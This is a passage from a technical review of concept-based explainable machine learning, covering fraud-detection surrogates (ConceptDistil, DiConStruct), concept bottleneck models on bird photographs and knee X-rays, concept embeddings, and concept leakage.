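| ConceptDistil, blocked gradient | 87.20 | 76.28 | 95.26 | 77.58 |

The standard version imitated both classifiers best, but its concept scores were one to two points lower than the concepts-only model's. Bento and colleagues take this to confirm a trade-off between the tasks.

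The results for the blocked gradient cast doubt on contamination as the cause. Blocking the gradient prevents the imitation loss from affecting the concepts, yet with LightGBM this version's concept AUC was slightly lower than the standard version's. Something else must have caused its drop from 78.12%, perhaps random variation between training runs or a choice of settings that favoured fidelity, and the same could be true of the standard version. The test set of 506 payments is also too small to reliably measure differences of about a point.

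It is hard to judge whether a fidelity of 91% is good, because the paper doesn't report how spread out the classifier's scores were. If the scores for these payments were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, a surrogate that always predicted 0.2 would have a fidelity of 90%. The scores may well be close together, because the sample contains the payments that the fraud system was least certain about. The errors could also matter in practice. The merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied had a review band only 117 points wide, and an average error of 86 points on the same scale would often put an order on the wrong side of a threshold.

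### DiConStruct and its causal graph

In a 2024 talk on *DiConStruct*, the group gave two reasons for moving beyond concept bottleneck models. One was the trade-off between decisions and explanations. The other was that such models offer no rigorous way to answer "what if" questions, such as how a patient's risk of a heart attack would change if she stopped smoking.

*DiConStruct* is also a surrogate, but it connects the concepts in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each concept's value depends on evidence of its own and on the concepts that point to it:

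$$\operatorname{logit}(c_k)=b_k+\operatorname{logit}(u_k)+\sum_j w_{jk}\operatorname{logit}(c_j)$$

Here $c_k$ is the probability of concept $k$, $u_k$ is the evidence for that concept alone, $b_k$ is a constant and $w_{jk}$ is the strength of the arrow from concept $j$. The logit turns a probability into a number that can be positive or negative, so a concept can lower the fraud score. ConceptDistil's weighted average doesn't allow this.

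Suppose "good customer history" has a probability of 0.8 and points to "suspicious device" with a strength of −0.5, and "suspicious device" points to the fraud score with a strength of 2. With no other evidence, the probability of a suspicious device is 0.33 and the fraud score is 0.20. If the analyst sets "good customer history" to 0.2 to see the effect of a poor history, the probability of a suspicious device rises to 0.67 and the fraud score to 0.80.

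The researchers call this the total effect of a concept. However, the procedure they describe holds the other concepts at their predicted values when recomputing the score. If followed literally, it would keep the device probability at 0.33 and give an effect of zero, because the history affects the score only through the device.

The graph comes from outside the model. The researchers inferred graphs from data with three algorithms, and also tried a trivial graph in which every concept points straight to the score. When one version of DiConStruct explained the fraud neural network, its mean fidelity was 96.4%, 96.6% and 96.1% with the inferred graphs and 96.4% with the trivial one. Fidelity therefore can't show which causal graph is right, or whether the arrows between concepts add anything.

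### Single-task models against joint bottlenecks

*DiConStruct* also reports the group's most striking figures against joint training. It compares models trained only for the decision with joint concept bottleneck models, which learn concepts and decision together. The comparison uses the fraud data and bird photographs, for which the decision was whether the bird is a warbler. Recall is again at a 5% false positive rate, and all figures are percentages.

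| Measure | Model | Birds | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, validation data | Decision only | 77.85 | 74.67 |
| | Joint bottleneck | 79.25 ± 0.98 | 48.42 ± 0.31 |
| Recall, test data | Decision only | 79.05 | 63.35 |
| | Joint bottleneck | 67.33 ± 2.13 | 47.47 ± 3.64 |
| Concept accuracy, test data | Concepts only | 76.07 ± 0.26 | 82.25 ± 0.19 |
| | Joint bottleneck | 75.76 ± 0.55 | 82.34 ± 0.08 |

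On the test data, the joint models' recall fell by 12 points on birds and 16 on fraud, while their concept accuracy barely changed. The researchers conclude that the tasks of predicting decisions and predicting concepts compete.

The fraud comparison probably exaggerates the loss in performance. The researchers trained the joint models on 460,000 uncertain payments and tested them on 107,000 more of the same kind. But they appear to have tested the decision-only models on the full test set, where many payments are easy to judge. The 68.31% recall they report for LightGBM is the same figure Bento and colleagues measured on the full set. The 2022 comparison, which doesn't seem to have this problem, showed a five-point gap between the neural network and the self-explaining network.

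The bird result is less consistent than it appears from the test figures, because the joint model was slightly better on the validation photographs. These models also based their decisions on only seven yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the bird's back is black. The researchers weighted the decision and concept losses equally throughout, so they may have missed a weighting that gives better decisions.

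The concept accuracies for fraud look high mainly because the concepts are usually absent. Always answering "absent" would be right about 81.7% of the time on average across the six concepts, and the trained models scored less than a percentage point higher. On birds, always giving the more common answer would be right only about 66% of the time, so the accuracies there do show that the models learned to recognise the concepts. The AUCs in the ConceptDistil paper show that models can predict fraud concepts better than chance, but the accuracies in *DiConStruct* can't show whether joint training helped or harmed concept prediction.

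### What fidelity can show about an explanation

A surrogate doesn't reduce fraud recall because it has no influence on the fraud score. The retailer keeps LightGBM's 68% recall, compared with 61% for the self-explaining network. However, the concepts shown to the analyst explain the surrogate, which only imitates LightGBM. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how closely the surrogate matches the way LightGBM produces its scores, and similar scores are weak evidence of that.

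Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the step from explanation to predicted score should be simple, because a complicated surrogate can reproduce the score without showing its user how the concepts lead to it. To check a faithfulness measure, they propose replacing the concepts with random ones and confirming that measured faithfulness falls. The earlier surrogate-based measures they tested, all for image models, failed this check.

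ConceptDistil might fail it too. Its attention network has up to four layers and takes the whole payment as input. If one concept has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the network can produce any score between those values by shifting weight from one to the other, whatever the two concepts mean. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a related problem in image models, where decisions computed from random concepts can be nearly as accurate as those computed from real ones. Feedzai's researchers could have tested for this by shuffling the concept labels between payments before training and comparing the fidelity.

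Fidelity is even less informative for one version of *DiConStruct*, which takes the classifier's own score as an input when it sets the strengths of the arrows. This version can match the score without modelling how the classifier computed it. Its fidelity on the fraud network was 99.3%, higher than the 97.9% of a model trained only to imitate, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra input is the reason.

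Surrogates with high fidelity can also give very different explanations. The researchers compared two explainers of the same fraud network that both performed well. One gave each concept nearly the same effect in every payment, while the other's effects varied across almost the whole possible range. According to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of safety-critical machine learning, when several surrogates imitate a model well, it is hard to tell which explanation is most meaningful.

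Critics discussed in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) call explanations of this kind mere rationalisations, because they match the model's real reasoning only by chance, if at all. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that simplified explanations can still be valuable if users know where they depart from the model. It adds that a self-explaining model is also a simplification, but of the world rather than of another model.

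A fraud detection system could partly meet that condition. It has both the classifier's score and the explainer's score for every payment, so it could show the analyst the gap between them and withhold the explanation when the gap is large. This would catch explanations that fail to reproduce the classifier's score, but it would miss those that reproduce it for the wrong reasons. In the version of DiConStruct that receives the classifier's score, the gap is almost always tiny, so the system would rarely withhold an explanation.

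The choice of concepts limits what any surrogate can reveal. The DiConStruct researchers expect their explanations to reveal the classifier's biases. But if the classifier relies on a customer's postcode and none of the six concepts covers postcodes, the surrogate has to attribute the effect to something else, such as "suspicious delivery". DiConStruct lists the assumption that the set of concepts is complete as a limitation.

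### What the surrogate gives up

Moving the concepts into a surrogate also means that they cannot improve the decision. Feedzai's results suggest that this is a small loss, because the self-explaining network caught less fraud than an ordinary one. But that network probably learned from the Concept Teachers' labels, which matched the analysts' judgement only moderately well, so it is unclear whether a larger set of human labels, or concepts more closely tied to fraud, would have helped.

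The analyst also loses the ability to correct the decision through its concepts. If she corrects a surrogate's concepts to show that the device is not suspicious, the surrogate can recompute its approximation of the fraud score, but the classifier's own score does not change. Training the surrogate on her corrections could improve later explanations but would not fix the classifier's mistakes. Human teaching as JOEL originally intended it, where one set of corrections is meant to improve both decisions and explanations, requires a model whose decision depends on the concepts.

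## Concept bottleneck models on birds and knee X-rays

Every network in the JOEL experiment learned from concept labels, so the results can't show how those labels affected the fraud decisions. In a study of concept bottleneck models published the same year, Koh and colleagues compared bottleneck models trained in three ways with a control, a decision-only model with the same layers trained on the same images.

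### The knees, the birds and their concepts

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people with knee arthritis or at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 people. The decision is a severity grade from 0 to 3, adapted from a scale that radiologists use. Ten concepts describe what radiologists look for when they assign the grade. Two measure how far the joint space has narrowed, on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Four measure bone spurs and four measure sclerosis (hardened bone), at the thighbone and shinbone on each side.

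These concepts are tied to the grade partly because of how they were labeled. Radiologists scored spurs and sclerosis only for people who had reached at least grade 2 on the original five-level scale, in either knee at any visit. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else, so many of the "absent" labels were inferred from the grade. They also left out eight rare features, such as cysts, because there were too few examples to learn from and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

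The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Its 112 yes-or-no concepts cover features such as wing colour and beak shape. Each photograph had labels from only one crowd worker, who had no expertise in birds, and workers disagreed about similar options, such as a red belly and a reddish-brown one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow received it, even if the wings were hidden. The bird labels therefore describe species, unlike the knee labels, which describe individual X-rays.

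### Independent, sequential and joint training

Let $g$ be the part of the network that turns an image $x$ into concepts, and $f$ the part that turns concepts into a decision. The true concept labels are $c$ and the true decision is $y$. As before, $\mathcal{L}_E$ is the concept loss and $\mathcal{L}_D$ the decision loss. The three schemes differ in the input to $f$ during training.

In independent training, engineers train the two parts separately, and $f$ learns from the true concept labels:

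$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_i \mathcal{L}_E(g(x_i),c_i),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i \mathcal{L}_D(f(c_i),y_i)$$

When the model is in use, $f$ receives predicted concepts instead, including their mistakes.

In sequential training, engineers train $g$ in the same way, freeze it, and then train $f$ on its predictions:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i \mathcal{L}_D(f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i)$$

If $g$ predicts leg colour no better than chance, a sequential decision layer learns to give leg colour little weight. An independent decision layer is trained only on true leg colours, so it gives the predicted ones as much weight as if they were correct.

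In joint training, which JOEL also uses, both parts learn together:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\left[\mathcal{L}_D(f(g(x_i)),y_i)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_E(g(x_i),c_i)\right]$$

In the joint model, the decision loss can also change the concepts. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the joint model becomes the decision-only model, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, it approaches the sequential one. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda=1$ for the X-rays and $\lambda=0.01$ for the birds, aiming to make decisions as accurate as possible while keeping the concepts accurate.

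In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and found no dominant training scheme. Training the concept predictor and the label predictor jointly lets them adapt to each other but can cause concept leakage. Training them independently usually works best if people will later correct the predicted concepts, but it requires concept labels for both parts.

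### Errors on decisions and concepts

For the X-rays, the table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of a mistake, with large mistakes counting more. Grades run from 0 to 3, and concept errors are in standard deviations. For the birds, the table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The ± figures are two standard deviations across repeated training runs.

| Model | X-ray grade, RMSE | X-ray concepts, RMSE | Bird species, % wrong | Bird concepts, % wrong |
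|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.529 ± 0.004 | 24.0 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.527 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 19.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 0.0 |
| Decision-only | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.680 ± 0.038 | 17.5 ± 0.8 | 9.3 ± 0.4 |
| Decision-only, without the narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | – | 17.3 ± 0.3 | – |
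| Parallel | 0.425 ± 0.010 | – | 16.2 ± 0.2 | – |

The decision-only model doesn't output concepts, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors by training a linear probe, a simple model that predicts each concept from the finished network's internal values. The probe predicted the concepts clearly less accurately than the bottleneck models did on both datasets, so a firm that wants concepts from its classifier has good reason to train on them from the start.

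The joint and sequential models graded the X-rays slightly better than the decision-only model, but they were less accurate on the birds. The joint model misidentified 24 more photographs per thousand than the decision-only model, and the sequential model 68 more. Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models' accuracy "competitive", which is fair for the X-rays but generous for the birds.

The parallel model learned from the same concept labels, but its decision didn't have to pass through the concepts, so it helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the bottleneck. It beat the decision-only model on both datasets, so training on the labels seems to have helped. On the X-rays, it achieved about two thirds of the joint model's improvement, and the two models' ranges overlap, so the bottleneck itself may have added nothing. On the birds, the joint model made 37 more errors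 per thousand than the parallel one because its decision had to pass through 112 numbers. In the JOEL results, by contrast, hierarchical models caught more fraud than parallel ones, so neither design is better for every task.

A decision-only model with a narrow layer of 112 unlabelled units did about as well as one without it. Accuracy fell only when those units also had to match the named concepts.

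The concept error of about 3% on birds is measured against species-level labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these agree with the original labels workers gave each photograph on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Counting only the labels that workers had marked as certain raised agreement to only about 84%. A network that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore get about 18% of the species-level labels wrong. To reach 3%, a network must supply concepts that are typical of the species whether or not the photograph shows them, which it can do by recognising the species first. This may also explain why the joint bird model had the lowest concept error, since training on species helps with labels that depend only on species.

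### Smaller training sets

Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on random subsets of the data. On the X-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training set, or about 5,300 of 21,340 images, to match the decision-only model trained on all of it. Each image came with ten concept labels and a grade, so the sequential model used roughly 59,000 labels, compared with 21,340 grades for the decision-only model. It therefore needed fewer images and patients but more labels. This can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new case may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor already examining an X-ray can more easily record a few extra findings.

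On the bird dataset, the joint and decision-only models were more accurate than the other bottleneck models at every training set size. The joint model had a slight advantage when data was scarce.

The researchers offer a simple theory of when concepts should help. It assumes that both the concepts and the decision are linear functions plus random noise, and that the concepts contain everything the decision needs. Excess error is the part of a model's error that more training data could remove. With $k$ concepts, $d$ input features, and noise variances $\sigma_C^2$ for the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ for the decision, a very large training set gives

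$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, decision-only}}\le 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2}$$

With 10 concepts and 1,000 input features, if the decision labels are four times as noisy as the concept labels, the bound is 1 − 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.21, so the bottleneck removes at least 79% of the excess error. If the concept labels are four times as noisy instead, the bound is 1 − 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.80, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 20%. Concepts should therefore help most when there are few of them and people can label them more reliably than the decision. Fraud is close to the opposite case, because its decision labels are more reliable than its concept labels.

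### Changed backgrounds

Ordinary image classifiers often use the background as a shortcut. To test whether predicting concepts reduces this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In training, each species always appeared in one kind of place, such as cuckoos on a forest path. At test time, they shuffled the pairings, so a cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop.

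| Model | Species, % wrong | Concepts, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-only | 62.7 ± 1.3 | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 48.2 ± 1.8 | 6.9 ± 0.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 49.6 ± 0.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |
| Independent bottleneck | 48.2 ± 0.8 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |

This is the clearest benefit of concepts in the study. The background identified the species during training but predicted individual concepts poorly, because at least ten species share each concept and their backgrounds differed. A network that used the background to predict "black wings" would often have been wrong.

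Even so, the bottleneck models were wrong almost half the time. The test also favored them, because the researchers tied the background to the species and left it only loosely related to the concepts. If every bird with black wings had appeared at the beach, the models could have learned to predict black wings from the background. Koh and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing. They report no parallel model for this test, so it is unclear whether the bottleneck was necessary or training on concept labels would have been enough.

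### Corrections inserted by a program

A bottleneck model lets someone replace a wrong concept and recompute the decision. Take an invented model that separates crows from ravens using plumage and size:

- crow score = 1 × (black) + 3 × (medium size)
- raven score = 1 × (black) + 3 × (large size)

Given a photograph of a raven, the network predicts 1.0 for "black", 0.8 for "medium" and 0.2 for "large". The crow score is 3.4 and the raven score is 1.6, which gives "crow" a probability of 86%. A birdwatcher sees that the bird is large. Because "medium" and "large" both describe size, her one correction sets "large" to 1 and "medium" to 0. The crow score falls to 1 and the raven score rises to 4, so the model predicts "raven" with a probability of 95%.

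Koh and colleagues grouped related bird concepts in this way. In their experiment, a program, rather than a birdwatcher or radiologist, inserted the true concept labels from the test data. The published curves therefore show how much the models could gain from perfect corrections. Measuring the gain from people's corrections requires a separate test, which Bogani and colleagues later ran.

On the X-rays, the program corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on validation data. Two corrections per X-ray reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, it corrected groups of concepts in random order, and accuracy rose substantially only after several groups. Many of those corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird.

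The true labels also contain hints about the answer. On the X-rays, some of the inserted zeros come from the grade, as described above. On the birds, each species has its own pattern of 112 labels, so a complete set of corrections would identify the species. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by withholding the species-level labels for body parts that the photograph didn't show. They still describe the bird results as optimistic, because the corrections contain no mistakes and all birds of a species share the same labels.

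Independent models benefited most from corrections on both datasets, as expected, since their decision layers had learned from true concept labels. On the X-rays, the independent model had slightly higher error than the others before any correction, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected.

True labels are hard to insert into the sequential and joint bird models because their decision layers take raw scores rather than probabilities, and no finite raw score corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. The program instead inserted a typical high or low value, the 95th or 5th percentile of the concept's scores in training. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose decision layer takes probabilities. Corrections worked better in this model, but error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

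When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with the concept weight reduced to 0.01, correcting its concept scores to the true values slightly increased its error. The decision layer had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts' names, so the true values made its predictions worse. Corrections were also less effective when a single linear layer replaced the X-ray model's small decision network, although accuracy before correction was similar. The researchers could not explain why. Accuracy on decisions and concepts is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will respond to corrections.

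### When the list of concepts is too short

A strict bottleneck can tell two classes apart only if their concepts differ. Suppose the invented bird model's list covers the colour of the wings, beak and body but leaves out size. Crows and ravens are black in all three places, so the decision layer receives the same values for both. If the test set has 60 crows and 40 ravens, the best possible model predicts "crow" every time and is right for 60 of the 100 birds. Neither better concept detection nor corrections would help, because every concept on the list is already right.

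More generally, if the concepts are strictly yes or no, the highest accuracy that any decision layer can reach is

$$\sum_{c}\max_{y} P(y,c)$$

which means choosing the most common class for each pattern of concepts. A list is complete when the concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the decision. Knab and colleagues describe completeness as the basis of the whole design. If it fails, useful information either gets lost at the bottleneck or passes through in the concept scores without matching their names.

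Whether the concepts in the bird dataset are enough to identify the species depends on how they are labeled. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from each photograph's original concept labels, without the image. The best was right 37.5% of the time, whereas Koh and colleagues' joint model was right 80% of the time. A model that predicts the concepts from the image could exceed 37.5%, because workers made labeling mistakes and an image can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label can't record. But with species-level labels, the same 112 concepts separate all 200 species. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the dataset as complete, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete.

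The usual remedy is a side channel, a set of extra units without concept labels that carry information from the image to the decision layer. In the crow and raven example, it could carry the bird's size and restore the lost accuracy.

But a side channel can also carry information the concepts already cover, so correcting a concept may not correct the prediction. Suppose a model computes its magpie score as 2 × (white wings) plus the side channel's contribution, and glare makes a crow's wings look white. The network predicts 0.9 for white wings, and the side channel, affected by the same glare, adds 3. The magpie score is 4.8 and the crow score is 2.5. If a person sets white wings to 0, the magpie score falls only to 3.0 and the model still answers "magpie", because the person can't correct the same mistake in the side channel.

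### Concept embeddings and residual channels

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, claimed to have built the first concept-based model that avoids the trade-off between accurate decisions, understandable concepts and effective corrections. Instead of a single number, each concept gets two lists of numbers, called embeddings. One, $\hat{\mathbf c}^+$, represents the concept as present in this image, and the other, $\hat{\mathbf c}^-$, represents it as absent. The network also predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

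$$\hat{\mathbf c}=\hat p\,\hat{\mathbf c}^{+}+(1-\hat p)\,\hat{\mathbf c}^{-}$$

Suppose the embeddings for "white wings" are (2, 1) for present and (0, −1) for absent, and the network predicts a probability of 0.1. The decision layer receives (0.2, −0.8). If a person corrects the concept to "present", the layer receives (2, 1) instead. To prepare the layer for such changes, the researchers inserted the true labels for a random quarter of the concepts during training, a method they call RandInt.

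Both embeddings come from the image, so they can carry details that the concept's name doesn't mention. These details make up for a short list of concepts. The researchers tested the embedding model on celebrity photographs with 256 classes and only six yes-or-no concepts. Six concepts can form at most 64 patterns, so a strict yes-or-no bottleneck could give at most 64 different answers. The embedding model was 5% more accurate than a network of the same size trained without concepts. On the study's other datasets, it did about as well as that network or better.

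The same study tested a hybrid model with an ordinary side channel, which had as many extra units as the embedding model. It made accurate decisions but barely responded to corrections. After several concepts were set to their true labels, it was less accurate than even the simple bottleneck models. Embedding models responded well because a correction replaces the whole embedding. They also tolerated a few wrong corrections, which the researchers attribute to useful information in the "wrong" embedding. But this also means the decision depends on more than the concept probabilities shown to the user.

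Marcou and colleagues keep a side channel, which they call a residual, but make it respond to corrections. Their network estimates how strongly each residual unit tends to vary with each concept. When a person corrects a concept, the model shifts the residual accordingly. For one concept and one residual unit, the new expected value is

$$\mu_r'=\mu_r+\frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}\,(z_c-\mu_c)$$

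where $\mu_c$ is the concept's predicted raw score, $z_c$ the corrected one, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the concept's score and $\sigma_{rc}$ the covariance of the two. In the magpie example, let the raw score for white wings be 2, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a residual unit that responds to pale plumage. Correcting the wings to −2 lowers that unit's score by 2, so the correction also reaches the copy of the mistake. The shift follows an estimated statistical link, so it can also be wrong, for example for a bird with dark wings and a genuinely pale belly.

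Marcou and colleagues tested their model on incomplete concept lists by cutting the bird concepts from 112 to 22, and the concepts in a dataset of 50 animal classes from 85 to 9. They report that it made more accurate decisions than competing concept models on incomplete lists, and that corrections were still effective.

Despite these designs, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists lower accuracy than opaque models as a fundamental limitation of concept bottlenecks. Alshami and colleagues find that models passing on only yes-or-no concepts often make less accurate decisions and are difficult to train.

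### Robots with missing concepts

On real images, it is hard to tell whether a model fails because of its design, a missing concept or bad labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data in *Measuring What Matters* to vary these separately. Their main task is to sort drawings of robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. A known rule based on body parts, with some randomness, determines each robot's type.

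The complete list has the seven concepts in the rule. One is whether the feet are pointed or flat. Feet come in ten shapes, but the training data contains only six. The incomplete list replaces this concept with a separate concept for each of those six shapes, as annotators might if they had never seen the other four. Four in ten test robots have one of the unfamiliar shapes. For these robots, all six foot concepts are false, so the list can't represent whether their feet are pointed.

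A third list has the same concepts as the incomplete one, but its labels come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. For this list, the researchers used a bottleneck design intended for automatic labels. A network that predicts only the decision reached 88% accuracy. The table shows accuracy after a program inserted true labels for the concepts the model was uncertain about.

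| Concept list | Model | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Bottleneck | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| | Embedding | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Incomplete | Bottleneck | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| | Embedding | 85.8 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Labels from CLIP | Bottleneck | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| | Embedding | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 84.8 |

With the complete list, the bottleneck model was at first less accurate than the decision-only network but overtook it after one concept was corrected to its true value. The bottleneck model with the incomplete list remained less accurate even when every concept was right, classifying 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly but only 77% of the others.

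Before any corrections, the embedding model did much better than the bottleneck on the incomplete list, as its designers would predict. But it didn't beat the decision-only network, so the advantage reported in 2022 doesn't carry over to this task. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the embeddings did contain the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but a probe trained on familiar feet couldn't reliably read it. The embeddings' extra capacity can restore missing information only if the decision layer has learned to use that information.

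Learning an incomplete list of concepts can itself make a model's decisions less accurate. Another design tested on the robots, the energy-based bottleneck, uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to make its initial decision. When the researchers removed the concept terms from its training loss, its decisions became eight percentage points more accurate.

The benefit of corrections also depends on their quality. Using the complete list, the researchers replaced the true labels with those of a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. The bottleneck model's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% with one correction, then fell to 86.0% when the expert answered for every uncertain concept. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time gave no benefit. Most of its mistakes were about whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needed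 correcting.

The researchers' other task, deciding whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, suits concepts especially well. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the board is valid exactly when all 27 are true. The models were trained on part of a set of 1,000 boards. They could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be right on 99% of the rest. On clear images, the bottleneck model handled 80% of the boards without help, compared with 3% for the decision-only network. The concept labels divided one hard problem into 27 easier ones and a simple rule. A fraud taxonomy has no such rule, because no combination of suspicious signs proves that a payment is fraudulent.

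The CLIP results in the table are the most worrying. Correcting the bottleneck model's concepts lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, which corrects nothing, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model's decisions had depended on information in the exact scores that isn't captured by the concepts' names.

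## Whether the decision rests on the taught concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues' robot model with labels from CLIP relied on information in its exact concept scores that the concepts' names do not express. This is called concept leakage. An analyst who reads "suspicious email" beside a fraud score can't see the leaked information, and correcting the concept may move the score in the wrong direction.

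A model trained on explanations may make better decisions without having learned anything from their content, because an extra training task changes a network even when its labels are meaningless.

### How a concept score can reveal the class

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so the true concept labels can't separate them. But suppose the network learns to score fur at 0.68 and tail at 0.62 for a cat, and the reverse for a dog. All four scores are above 0.5, so a user reads "fur, tail" for both animals. A decision layer can still tell them apart by computing 50 × (fur − tail), which is positive for the cat and negative for the dog.

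| Case | Fur | Tail | Cat score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.68 | 0.62 | 3 | 95% |
| Dog | 0.62 | 0.68 | −3 | 5% |
| Dog, after a person sets fur to 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 16 | over 99% |
| Either animal, after a person sets both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Both corrections in the table are accurate, but they make the model's predictions worse. Setting only "fur" to 1 changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat", both with high confidence.

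Joint training favors this arrangement. If the network gave every concept a score of 0.65, the decision layer could do no better than chance, and the decision loss would be 0.693. The pattern of 0.68 and 0.62 lowers that loss to 0.049 and raises the concept loss by only 0.002. The total loss would fall even if the concept loss had 100 times the weight of the decision loss. Concept accuracy, measured with a threshold of 0.5, wouldn't change.

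Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $C_i$ is the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the network's representation of it and $Y$ the decision label, task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true label for fur gives 0 bits of information about the animal, while the score gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify it. Inter-concept leakage is the same inequality with another concept's label in place of $Y$, as when a score for "wing colour" also reveals beak shape. Because real concept representations are continuous and often have many dimensions, researchers can only estimate these quantities, as in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), or use indirect tests.

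### Concepts that have nothing to do with the decision

One such test gives a model concepts that are no use for the decision. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a model judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image. Half the remaining digits were odd, so a decision based on the concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but the model was right 69% of the time.

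The researchers trained the two parts in sequence, freezing the finished concept network before the decision layer was trained on any odd or even labels. Joint training therefore can't be the only cause of leakage. The concept network's confidence that an image is not a 4 varies slightly with the image's shape, and the decision layer can use these small differences. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

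Mahinpei and colleagues then used concepts with no meaning. They drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. The task was again to separate even digits from odd ones, using only images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. One decision layer received the yes-or-no labels and another received a network's predicted probabilities.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from probabilities |
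|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network with access to all the pixels reached 99%. So a bottleneck model with 100 meaningless concepts can come within seven percentage points of a model without a bottleneck. Yes-or-no labels leak less information, but the 78% accuracy reached with them is still far above chance, because the answers to enough arbitrary questions about an image will eventually describe it. An accurate bottleneck model is therefore weak evidence that its concepts matter to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that the predicted probability of "increased tremors" could be a good predictor of Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease don't go together in the data.

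### Too few concepts

A list of concepts can also be relevant but incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, each case has three independent numbers, and the decision is whether at least two of them are positive. A model that learns only whether the first two are positive can decide the half of cases where both have the same sign. In the other half, the decision depends on the third number, and the model has to guess. Using the two concepts perfectly therefore gives 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875, and a network trained on their true labels scored exactly that. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts had an AUC of 0.999.

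The scores for the two labelled concepts also contained information about the missing one. Each score predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were unrelated. The researchers added an unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept, but it didn't reliably do so, and the two labelled scores still predicted the third number with AUCs of nearly 0.7.

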